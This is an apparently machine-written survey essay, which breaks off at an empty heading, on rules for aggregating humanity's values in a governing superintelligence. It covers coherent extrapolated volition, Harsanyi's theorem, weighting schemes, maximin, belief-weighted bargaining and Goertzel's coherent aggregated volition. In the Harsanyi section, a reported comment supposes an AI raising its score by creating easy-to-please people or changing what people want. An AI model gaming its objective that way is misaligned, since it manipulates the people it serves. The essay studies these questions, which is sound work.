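# Rules for combining everyone's values in a governing superintelligence: the alternatives to coherent extrapolated volition

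## One AI ruling for people who disagree

A sovereign AI is an artificial intelligence that acts on its own judgement across the whole world, with no human authority above it. No such system exists, but researchers who expect machines far more capable than people have asked for two decades what goal one should have. The people living under it would want incompatible things, so its designers would need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's values or preferences into one goal, policy or decision. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) while at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under CEV, the AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, where those wishes agree. Other writers have proposed adding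 up everyone's preferences, blending them, giving people separate worlds, bargaining on their behalf, or having an AI help them deliberate.

The term "sovereign" comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means any AI that acts autonomously towards possibly long-range objectives. Grace's reading-group notes on the book, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), list sovereigns alongside oracles, which only answer questions, and genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next. Grace points out that an AI with an office job would count as a sovereign. The dispute over aggregation rules concerns a much narrower case, a single AI that governs everybody. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky describes a "CEV-style Sovereign" as a system that accepts no human input meant to stop it. He judges it out of reach for a first attempt because human values are too complicated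 to teach a machine in one try. Arbital's wiki entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* likewise reserves CEV for a project's second AI, after a limited one that performs assigned tasks.

Building an obedient AI first may not let us put off the question. According to a reply in the discussion of Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), such an AI would not stop anyone from building a sovereign later. That seems right, since its owners could tell it to help build one.

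Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers cannot leave the choice of rule to the machine. If an AI is to act on society's views, its designers must first decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). The AI could revisit all three decisions later, but only by using the settings it started with. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which came about when men voted for it. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that existing approaches to giving AI human values also tend to combine different people's views, often implicitly. The choice of rule matters more for a governing superintelligence because people would have no other one to switch to.

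### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request but wouldn't get him the diamond, so his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Extrapolation gets from the request to the volition by predicting what a person would want after learning more and reflecting further.

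Yudkowsky's formula for coherent extrapolated volition asks what humanity would want with more knowledge and quicker minds, after maturing together, and if people "were more the people we wished we were". He has in mind something like a detailed model of each mind. The AI could add missing knowledge to the model, let the modelled person think for a year, and look at their opinions after fifty years of growing up. The condition about the people we wished we were can exclude something a person has decided to do. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and the explanation is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

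Three quantities make a prediction of a person's extrapolated wish less trustworthy. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as with someone who would refuse a banana if given one and complain if not given one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are today.

The AI then acts only where the extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky calls this agreement coherence. It increases when more people share a wish and hold it more strongly and consistently, and decreases when others oppose it. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing a specific outcome also takes less agreement than steering everyone towards one. Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That would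 be a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. Where the predictions become too chaotic, the AI must not guess. It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it suspends or shuts down.

Yudkowsky calls CEV an initial dynamic and did not intend it as a permanent constitution. It would first work out what procedure humanity would want in its place, which might be another AI, a legislature, or something quite different.

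### What the 2004 paper leaves open

Yudkowsky more or less stipulates that the people who count are the billions alive when the AI starts. Chimpanzees count only if extrapolated humans choose to include them. Arbital defends this boundary by arguing that living people can protest or withdraw their support, while animals and the dead cannot, and that extrapolated humans will count animals if doing so is right. Young children and uncontacted tribes count despite having no power, because they will live in the resulting future. An unsigned comment beneath this defence lists rival rules, including equal weight for every creature whose wishes could plausibly be extrapolated, equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, and weight in proportion to present influence. The commenter sees no obvious point of agreement among them, and adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of the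 researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. Baum worries more about future generations, who could vastly outnumber the living and whose interests people tend to discount. The suffrage comparison applies to all these cases, because the first electorate decides about everyone else.

How to weigh wishes is even less settled. The comparison of 60% with 10% has no unit of strength, and strength is hard to measure when people hold "sacred" values that they refuse to trade for anything. Baum imagines one person who thinks nobody may ever pollute to excess and another who thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. Both wishes are infinitely strong, and they conflict. Capping the strength of wishes would give the designers a usable number, but it would misrepresent how strongly both people hold their values.

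Yudkowsky also partly withdrew his weighing rule within the paper. Two days after writing it, he decided that requiring compromise might make the starting procedure too hard to replace, so he demoted the rules about coherence to features that humanity might want later. In the questions and answers at the end of the paper, the remaining proposal often looks like a majority vote among extrapolated selves, even though the paper earlier denies that coherence is a majority vote.

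Yudkowsky accepts that people's extrapolated wishes may never converge. In that case, he would let the AI vary how far it extrapolates and try two orders of evaluation, and if the wishes still don't converge, it should fail. He later clarified, in a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, that the AI should act only on the coherent parts and keep acceptable options open elsewhere. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone would want protection from a machine that turns people into paperclips, but they wouldn't agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should provide the protection and leave the toppings alone. The hope is that disagreement survives mainly where it is harmless, but people also disagree about religion, borders and the treatment of animals. If those disagreements survive extrapolation, choosing to leave them alone will benefit some and harm others.

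In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) thought convergence was unlikely however powerful the computer, because a prediction of humanity's future is a range of possible futures, and humanity might not have the same volition in all of them. This objection is not decisive, since Yudkowsky had already allowed for such a range, which he called spread. Hibbard also objected that an AI that shuts down safely when it finds no agreement does nothing to prevent other people from building one by another method. That objection is harder to answer. He preferred continuing interaction between the AI and humanity to an answer computed in advance. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, objected to extrapolation itself and in 2010 proposed a rule without it.

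### The objection and five tests

The general objection to CEV, and to every rule like it, is that one ruler cannot fairly represent everyone. People want different things, and no arrangement satisfies them all. Somebody must therefore choose how to combine their wishes, and any choice favours some people over others. Those who lose out never agreed to the method, and telling them that the outcome is humanity's own will does not help them. On this view, the designers indirectly rule everyone by choosing the method.

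Arbital treats a version of this as a common first reaction and answers that some choices are still less selfish than others. If someone is going to build the AI, doing what everyone would predictably agree on is about the least obnoxious thing to do with it. Just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to let experiment decide, people who disagree about values might agree on CEV. The comparison holds only in part, because the scientists are asking the same question, whereas Arbital concedes that people probably do not all share the same implicit moral questions.

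Philosophers dispute whether any formula could meet the objection in principle. It is easier to check how far a particular rule meets it, using five tests.

- Everyone counts. CEV starts well here, with every living person in the extrapolation. Nothing guarantees that they stay in it: Yudkowsky grants that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent group, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%.
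- The result does not depend on who builds the system. Yudkowsky insists that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He also admits that different starting definitions of volition may lead to different final ones, and he would let the builders try up to three, which he prices at 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three).
- Minorities are protected. Under CEV a small group that cares intensely can block a lukewarm majority, as vegans might on behalf of animals. It has no such protection if the majority cares intensely too. Yudkowsky declined to write in a bill of rights because he expected to get several of the rights wrong. Arbital suggests a patch, in which the AI extrapolates the project's contributors separately and gives them a yes-or-no vote on the result for everyone. This helps a minority that happens to include the contributors, at the price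 of making the result depend on who built the system.
- Gaming does not pay, so that nobody gets a better result by misreporting what they want or by rigging the process. CEV would work from models of minds and not from ballots, which ought to make lying harder. Lying is not the only way to cheat, however. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, from Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that standing, measurement and aggregation are all open to manipulation. If AIs had votes, for instance, someone could make a great many copies of one.
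- People can contest the result. Until the launch becomes irrevocable, the builders may switch the AI off, and Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. He forbids them to steer. Ordinary people get neither power, though he expects direct voting to take over once they are wise enough. Until then his answer is that if people would predictably scream later, the rules change now. But a predicted objection is not the same as an actual one, and a person whose objection the AI failed to predict has nowhere to take it.

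### Three blocs and three policies

This small example uses invented numbers to compare rules. A sovereign AI governs three equal-sized blocs of people and must choose among policies P, Q and R.

| | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Q | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry is a utility, a number for how much a bloc prefers an outcome, measured by the gambles the bloc would accept. Economists call such a gamble a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Bloc 1's utility of 7 for Q means that it is indifferent between getting Q for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of P and a 30% chance of the status quo. Bloc 3 is indifferent between getting Q for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of R and a 20% chance of the status quo.

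A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and no one worse off, as judged by each person's own values. Moving from the status quo to any of the three policies is a Pareto improvement, even for P, which leaves bloc 3 where it was. Switching from one policy to another never is, because some bloc always loses. The criterion therefore gives a reason to leave the status quo but doesn't help in choosing among the three policies.

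The status quo here is also the disagreement point, what each party gets if they reach no agreement. A badly chosen disagreement point can ruin everything that follows, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in a 2023 addition to Arbital that credits Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV. Bostrom had suggested resolving moral conflicts by negotiation in an imaginary parliament, where each party had some chance of becoming dictator if the talks failed. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and that any other dictator would create heaven. For an ordinary person, the expected value of failed talks is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. This is slightly below 0, so the other 99% would do better to surrender all the world's resources in exchange for being left unharmed.

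In the table, majority voting selects P, which beats both Q and R by two blocs to one, and bloc 3 gets nothing. Ballots record only how each bloc ranks the policies, so P would still win if it were worth −1,000 to bloc 3 instead of 0. The rule counts everyone but gives a minority no protection. With other preferences, it may not produce a winner. Baum recounts the paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, in which one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

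CEV gives no definite answer for the three blocs, even if the table already shows what they would want after extrapolation. All of them prefer Q and R to the status quo. Two blocs like P best, and bloc 3 would much rather have R. Yudkowsky never specified the weights that determine whether bloc 3's opposition is strong enough to stop P. If the AI waits until the blocs agree on a single policy, all three blocs stay at zero.

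Choosing those weights requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. Moving from P to Q lowers the utilities of blocs 1 and 2 by three points each and raises bloc 3's by four. Lotteries cannot establish whether this move does more harm than good, because they only relate a bloc's utilities to one another. If every number in bloc 3's column were doubled, the bloc would accept exactly the same gambles, but its gain from the move would be eight points, more than the six that the other two blocs lose together.

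## Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 and the case for a weighted sum

Condorcet's cycle is a failure of one voting rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, every rule that uses only people's rankings violates at least one of several modest conditions. Peitler and Schlag (2024) list five such conditions in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*.

- Society's ranking covers every pair of options.
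- The ranking never runs in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- No one person's ranking always prevails.
- When society chooses from a menu, it ignores how people rank options that are not on the menu.

They add that Arrow also assumed, without stating it, that society keeps the same ranking whichever options are on the menu.

The Borda rule violates that unstated assumption. It gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. With one vote for each of the three blocs, P scores 4 points, Q scores 3 and R scores 2. If two near-copies of Q are added to the menu and every bloc ranks them just below the original, P scores 8 and Q scores 9. Q now wins, although no bloc has changed its ranking of P and Q. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) finds the same weakness in the usual way of training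 language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a scoring model is trained on their choices to determine which answers to reward. With unlimited comparisons, the scores would rank answers exactly as the Borda rule does. Extra paraphrases of one answer can therefore change the scores.

Rankings also leave out how much is at stake, so P would win a vote even if it were a disaster for bloc 3. In an example that Peitler and Schlag borrow, four kindergarten children outvote a fifth to get one extra toy each, and the fifth dies of a curable illness. To avoid this, a rule has to take into account that the fifth child cares far more about the outcome than the other four do.

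### The theorem and its proof

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) asked how a rational and benevolent planner would rank lotteries that affect everyone. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves states the theorem for a fixed, finite population and a finite list of outcomes, each specific enough to determine how well off everybody is. The theorem has three premises.

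- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys expected-utility theory.
- The planner's ranking obeys it too.
- If lottery A is at least as good as lottery B for everyone, the planner ranks A at least as high. If A is also better for someone, the planner ranks A higher.

It follows that the planner ranks lotteries by the expected value of a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, where uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is a fixed positive weight for that person.

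Expected-utility theory has four requirements. A person must be able to compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons must never run in a circle. Mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both lotteries must not change which one the person prefers. And no outcome can be so bad that the person would refuse even the smallest chance of it, whatever the reward. Real people break these rules. Baum's two campaigners, each with an infinitely strong wish about pollution or driving, break the last one. Many people break the first because they cannot rank every pair of options, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends Harsanyi's approach to them.

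Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little more than coin tosses. Take two people, Ann and Bob, and set each person's utility at 0 for a bad outcome and 1 for a good one. Let M(a, b) be the planner's utility when Ann's utility is a and Bob's is b, with M(0, 0) = 0.

Now compare two ways of using a coin. With the "together" coin, heads gives Ann a and Bob b, and tails gives both of them 0. With the "separate" coin, heads gives Ann a and Bob 0, while tails gives Ann 0 and Bob b. Ann has a 50% chance of a either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of b, so neither of them minds which coin the planner uses. By the third premise the planner cannot mind either, so the two coins have the same expected utility for the planner:

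½M(a, b) + ½M(0, 0) = ½M(a, 0) + ½M(0, b)

Since M(0, 0) is zero, M(a, b) = M(a, 0) + M(0, b). The planner's concerns for Ann and for Bob are therefore separate terms.

If Ann's utility is a and Bob's is 0, Ann is indifferent between this outcome and a lottery that gives her 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. Bob gets 0 in both cases, so he is indifferent too, and the planner must be as well. Hence M(a, 0) = a × M(1, 0). Ann's weight is the fixed number M(1, 0), and Bob's is M(0, 1). Adding the two terms gives the planner's utility, which is Ann's weight times a plus Bob's weight times b.

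The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can go with any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that other proofs drop this assumption, but then several sets of weights may fit the same planner. The three blocs are such a case, because they face only four outcomes.

### Why it attracts designers of an AI

Many designers picture a very capable AI as a system that maximises expected utility. If they also want it never to choose something that is worse for everybody, the theorem implies that it must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. A LessWrong post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, argues from this that adding a term for equality risks a choice that humanity unanimously rejects. Suppose an AI maximises the expected utility of whoever ends up worse off. It can give two people a utility of 4 each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10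 and the other 0. The worse-off person gets 0 after every toss, so the AI chooses 4 each. Yet both people would prefer the toss, which has an expected utility of 5 for each of them.

This is a strong argument against adding such a term to an expected-utility maximiser, though a critic can still reject one of the premises. One commenter asked how likely the bad case was, since the mere possibility of failure need not settle the matter. The author answered that it would be tempting to patch the AI with a special instruction to do whatever is best for everyone, and that the patched AI would no longer maximise expected utility. Another commenter pointed out that the theorem applies only to a fixed population with fixed preferences. An AI that served whatever preferences existed at each moment could raise its score by creating people who are easy to please or by changing what people want.

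Developers of current systems use the theorem too. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites it to justify training a language model on the sum of its users' utilities. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the theorem does not strictly apply, because these utilities concern definite answers and not lotteries. Ordinary training also fails to reach the best sum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers how total welfare changes if the developers give one source of training data slightly more influence. At the utilitarian optimum, total welfare would not change, whichever source they chose. Training on human feedback guarantees only that the gains and losses across sources cancel out on average.

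### Choosing the weights

The theorem establishes that the weights exist but does not fix them. For the three blocs, different weights select different policies.

| How the planner adds | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities as they stand | 19 | 17 | 15 | P |
| Bloc 3 counts double | 19 | 21 | 20 | Q |
| Bloc 3 counts four times | 19 | 29 | 30 | R |
| Each bloc scaled 0 to 1, status quo on the menu | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.06 | Q |
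| Each bloc scaled 0 to 1, status quo off the menu | 2.00 | 1.45 | 1.00 | P |

If blocs 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1, P wins when bloc 3's weight is below 1.5, Q wins between 1.5 and 3, and R wins above 3. Adding the numbers as they stand isn't neutral, because the unit in each column is arbitrary. It would also reward a bloc for exaggerating.

An obvious fix is to give every bloc the same scale, with the status quo at 0 and the bloc's favourite policy at 1. The utility of Q then changes from 7 to 0.7 for bloc 1, from 6 to 0.67 for bloc 2 and from 4 to 0.8 for bloc 3, and Q wins with a total of 2.17. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of this rule by relaxing Arrow's restrictions one at a time. If society's ranking may depend on the menu, each person's scale runs from the worst option on the menu to the best. If it may instead depend on options outside the menu, the scale runs from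 the worst conceivable option to the best.

Both versions require the designers to decide which options count. If they exclude doing nothing, R becomes the worst policy for blocs 1 and 2 and drops to 0 on their scales, and P wins. Or suppose they scale by conceivable options, and one of these would give bloc 3 a utility of −95 and the other blocs 0. The difference between P and R then shrinks to 0.05 on bloc 3's scale, and P wins again, with 2.95 against 2.36 for Q. A group would have less say over everyday policy because it had something terrible to fear.

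Arrow's problem has in effect come back, because Harsanyi's theorem covers one fixed set of preferences, while a rule must also settle how the weights change when preferences change. Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule can do this while treating everyone alike, satisfying Harsanyi's premises and keeping both of Arrow's restrictions on information. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, narrow the choice. They call utilities comparable when one common unit measures all of them. They show that Harsanyi's sum, the sum of 0-to-1 utilities and the Nash product from bargaining theory are all sums of comparable utilities, differing only in the unit. When people's preferences are varied enough, every other valid sum is a simple combination of these. Somebody still has to pick the unit, and Caradonna and Raines accept that this may take a value judgement.

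*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages stakeholders' priorities after scaling each person's weights so that their squares add up to one. Scaling the weights themselves to add up to one would also work, but it would give a different result. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about criterion A, and another cares equally about A and B. A ends up about 2.4 times as important as B under the squared scaling, and three times as important under the plain scaling.

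### What the utilities measure

Harsanyi thought his theorem gave a foundation to utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that his utilities are derived from people's choices among gambles, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they measure well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a utility that is the square root of well-being. If two people have five units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has ten units and the other has none, the sum is about 3.2. Total well-being is ten in both cases, so a utilitarian would be indifferent, but a planner who adds utilities prefers the equal division. This planner satisfies every premise of the theorem but is a prioritarian, someone who gives extra importance to gains for badly off people.

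The objection matters for a sovereign AI because people differ in how much risk they will accept. Suppose well-being, w, runs from 0 to 100, a bold person's utility is w/100, and a cautious person's is √w/10, so both utilities run from 0 to 1. Raising the bold person's well-being from 0 to 25 adds 0.25 to the sum, while the same improvement for the cautious person adds 0.5. The AI would treat the cautious person's gain as twice as large only because that person dislikes gambling.

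Greaves answers that Harsanyi overlooked no fact about well-being. Before decision theory, she argues, talk of well-being was vague in the way that "twice as big" is vague when applied to boxes. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" might refer to their sides or to their volume. Harsanyi was therefore entitled to use gambles to make talk of well-being precise. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, take up Sen's challenge more directly. They assume an independent utilitarian ranking of riskless options and show that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must follow a weighted version of the sum used in that ranking.

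These replies restore much of the link with utilitarianism, but they do not determine the weights, as Greaves accepts. Impartiality might determine them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the principle that swapping two people's levels of well-being never makes an outcome better or worse. Everyone then has the same utility function, measured on the same scale, so the planner can add up utilities with equal weights. This implies that a given risk to well-being is equally worth taking for everyone, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk themselves find incredible. If an AI were built on people's actual choices, those choices would reflect disagreement between bold and cautious people about which risks are worth taking.

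### Fair chances

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that the planner must maximise expected utility. Suppose Ann and Bob both need the only dose of a medicine, and the planner thinks it equally good to give it to either. Tossing a coin then has the same expected utility as giving the dose to Ann. Most people would say the toss is better, since it gives Bob a chance. A planner who maximises expected utility cannot agree, because such a planner never ranks a lottery above all of its possible results.

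A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the planner has described the outcomes in too little detail. If it is worse for Bob to lose without a chance than to lose a fair toss, these are different outcomes with different utilities, and the sum is already higher with the toss. This reply works if people care about being treated fairly, but not if they care only about the medicine. An outsider might think the toss fairer even then.

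A commenter on the LessWrong post gave a version in which fairness affects whether anyone accepts the AI. One agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants 90% turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. A coin toss would give each a 50% chance, so both would prefer it to fighting. An AI that maximises a weighted sum has no reason to toss. If it makes paperclips, the staple-lover's chance falls from 30% to zero, so that agent would do better to fight the project. Somebody suggested tossing the coin first and then building the AI with whichever goal wins. The reply was that the people would then have ensured fairness themselves, and the AI would only carry out the result. That does not seem a serious defect if everyone trusts the toss, but it does mean that the fairness doesn't come from the weighted sum.

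### The worst-off and the veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls defended a different rule, maximin, which picks the option under which the worst-off member does best. For the three blocs, the lowest utility is 0 under P, 4 under Q and 5 under R, so maximin picks R. Rawls argued for the rule by imagining people who choose the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be.

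Harsanyi had used the same device to reach the opposite result. His impartial observer has an equal chance of taking anyone's place and maximises expected utility. If the three columns share a unit, this observer expects 19/3, or about 6.3, from P, 5.7 from Q and 5 from R, and so chooses P. The disagreement is over how to choose under ignorance. Harsanyi's side has the more standard decision theory, and maximin has some strange results, such as ranking R above a policy that gave the blocs 100, 100 and 4.99. But treating P as a gamble is odd too, because the members of bloc 3 get 0 without having had a chance at the gains, which go to other people.

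Maximin also has the problem of comparing people. On the 0-to-1 scales, the lowest utility under Q is bloc 2's 0.67 and the lowest under R is bloc 1's 0.5, so maximin picks Q.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Weidinger et al., PNAS, 2023) reports five studies, with 2,508 participants in total, on what principles people choose for an AI from behind a veil of ignorance. In one set-up, members of a group harvested trees, and some had much poorer fields than others. An AI assistant could help either whoever would raise the group's total most or the worst-off. Participants who did not know their own position chose help for the worst-off more often than those who did. They also cited fairness more often when explaining their choices, and were more likely to stand by those choices after learning their position. Neither attitudes to risk nor political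 views explained the difference well.

The result counts against the idea that people behind a veil reason as Harsanyi's observer does. It is weaker evidence for maximin, because prioritarians also favor helping the worst-off, though they would stop if everyone else lost too much. Participants in the studies also chose between two principles for an assistant in a small group, which is very different from choosing a constitution for a sovereign AI.

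### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone attaches the same probabilities to the outcomes. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, drop this assumption for a machine that serves several people and makes observations over time. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second plan.

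No robot with fixed weights will reliably carry it out. If the weights are one half each, giving the whole cake to one person scores 15 and halving it scores 20, so the robot always halves it. If the weights are unequal enough to change this, the robot gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

Critch and Russell characterise every Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one where no alternative would be better for someone and worse for no one, as each person sees it. To follow such a policy, the machine must estimate each person's gains using that person's own beliefs, and multiply each person's starting weight by the probability their beliefs gave to what the machine has observed. Priority therefore shifts towards the people whose beliefs best predict the machine's observations. If everyone has the same beliefs, the multipliers are equal, so the relative weights stay fixed, as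 in Harsanyi's theorem.

Two people start with weights of 0.5 each. One gives heads a probability of 0.9, and the other gives it 0.1. When the coin lands heads, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. If both keep the same odds for the next toss, a second head would make the ratio 81 to 1, and a tail would make the weights equal again. Both would sign the agreement because, before the first toss, each expected to hold 82% of the total weight afterwards (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), although they cannot both be right.

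Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, describes such a machine as a device for settling bets. He argues that the parties must accept the shifting weights or pass up a deal that both of them prefer. In his example, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If the two start with equal weights and no Horsemen come, the machine multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to this outcome, 0.1 for Alice and 0.8 for Bob, so Alice's share drops from a half to a ninth.

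If two companies buy a system together, their consent would do much to make this fair, because they can take advice and walk away. Critch also assumes that each side knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its own beliefs. He acknowledges three limits of his result. A policy that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, so a fair deal must also respect what each side would get without an agreement. People might lie about their beliefs. Someone who knows that the other side has better information should want to learn it before betting.

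Under a sovereign AI, most of the people whose interests lost weight would never have bargained. Their consent would be a prediction that they would have agreed, and many would owe their beliefs to where they grew up or how they were schooled. Even actual agreement proves less than it seems to. Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. Alice and Bob both welcomed the bet because at least one of them was badly mistaken. That is a good reason to stop relying on the loser's predictions, but a much worse reason to give the loser's interests a ninth of the weight for as long as the AI rules.

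Coherent extrapolated volition would remove much of this difficulty, since it is based on what people would want if they knew more. The LessWrong post proposes the same for Harsanyi's theorem, with the AI applying the Pareto condition to what everyone would want if they knew the probabilities as well as it did. The weights would then stay fixed, so Alice would keep her half, but the AI would use it for what she would want if she no longer expected the Horsemen.

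## Coherent aggregated volition, 2010

Ben Goertzel (2010) proposed coherent aggregated volition (CAV) in a blog post of the same name, as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He thought CEV's main fault was that an AI that corrects people's beliefs before serving them serves predicted versions of them instead of the people who exist. CAV works from what people want and believe now. It is a search for one consistent, compact set of goals and beliefs that lies close to everybody's. CAV concerns only what an AI's goals should be. Goertzel treated separately the problems of making an AI pursue its goals rationally and keeping those goals stable while the AI rewrites its own code. He didn't claim that CAV would be provably safe, and he doubted that CEV would be either.

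### Against extrapolation

Yudkowsky had excluded Fred's decision to kill Steve from Fred's volition because it came from a hatred that Fred disapproved of. In Goertzel's version of the story, Fred also decides to marry Susie. He says it is because she is so smart and sexy, but the real reason is that she reminds him of his mother. Fred also believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and a Fred without the unconscious attraction to his mother would find the marriage disgusting. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, Fred doesn't really want to marry Susie. Goertzel would be extremely wary of any being that told him such a thing and then acted on it, and he supposes that most people would feel the same. He prefers the ordinary sense of "volition", roughly what a person chooses, in which Fred's volition is to kill Steve and marry Susie.

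An AI that takes everyone into account doesn't need a theory of Fred's deeper self to stop the murder, because Steve wants to live. Nobody has a comparable objection to the marriage. The example is therefore a good argument against extrapolation that overrides people when no one else needs protection, but a weaker one against extrapolation that only corrects mistakes. If Fred asks for box A because he mistakenly thinks it holds the diamond, he would presumably be glad to get box B.

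Goertzel also doubts that there is a single Fred to extrapolate. Fred's wishes are inconsistent, so he could develop into many people, depending on what happens to him and on chaotic processes in his mind. The AI could average these future Freds, but different kinds of average may give different answers, and the present Fred might not regard any of them as himself. Yudkowsky's remedy was for the AI to hold back where its predictions varied too widely. That would prevent some bad guesses, but if most people are like Fred, it would leave the AI with little to act on.

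Goertzel (2005) had raised a similar worry on a mailing list, in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*. He supposed that minds which keep learning settle into one of a few end states, and that a person's surroundings help determine which one that person's mind reaches. The AI could adopt the end state that most people would reach, averaged over all plausible surroundings, but he wasn't comfortable with deciding the future that way. It could also divide the universe among the end states in proportion to their probabilities, but perhaps minds in none of those states would want that. He suggested that humanity study the first extrapolation, extrapolate again from what people wanted after studying it, and repeat this until the results agreed for several rounds in a row. He offered this mainly for amusement, but he liked that it gave living people an explicit part in deciding their own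 fate.

Goertzel raises the same concern in 2010. He argues that part of being Fred is finding out for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way. If an AI works this out first and arranges the world accordingly, Fred never gets to. CAV would instead summarise humanity as it is and then evolve along with it. Goertzel doesn't specify how often the AI would repeat the search, but his argument depends on this, because an AI that ran the search only once would hold people to the views they had on that day.

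### What CAV keeps from CEV

Roko Mijic had recently listed five desirable properties for a superintelligence, treating CEV as one of many ways to achieve them.

- Meta-algorithm: the AI takes most of its goals from human minds while it runs, and its programmers write in few of them beforehand.
- Factually correct beliefs: the AI modifies wishes that rest on factual mistakes.
- Singleton: people build only one superintelligence, and it controls the entire future.
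- Reflection: individuals or groups reconsider their preferences and revise them.
- Preference aggregation: the AI somehow combines the preferences of a whole group.

Goertzel accepts the meta-algorithm, reflection and aggregation as good requirements. He thinks it is too early to decide whether there should be only one superintelligence, and CAV could supply goals for a single ruler or for one AI among many. He wants factual correction to favour the truth without always overriding people's attitudes. Someone who has built a life around a false belief may react unpredictably to losing it, and the reaction will depend on how everyone around them reacts.

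CAV is weakest on reflection. Goertzel suggests comparing the result with the goals and beliefs people show when they are reflective, rather than when they are in a rage. He acknowledges that this involves far less reflection than CEV does.

### Searching for one set

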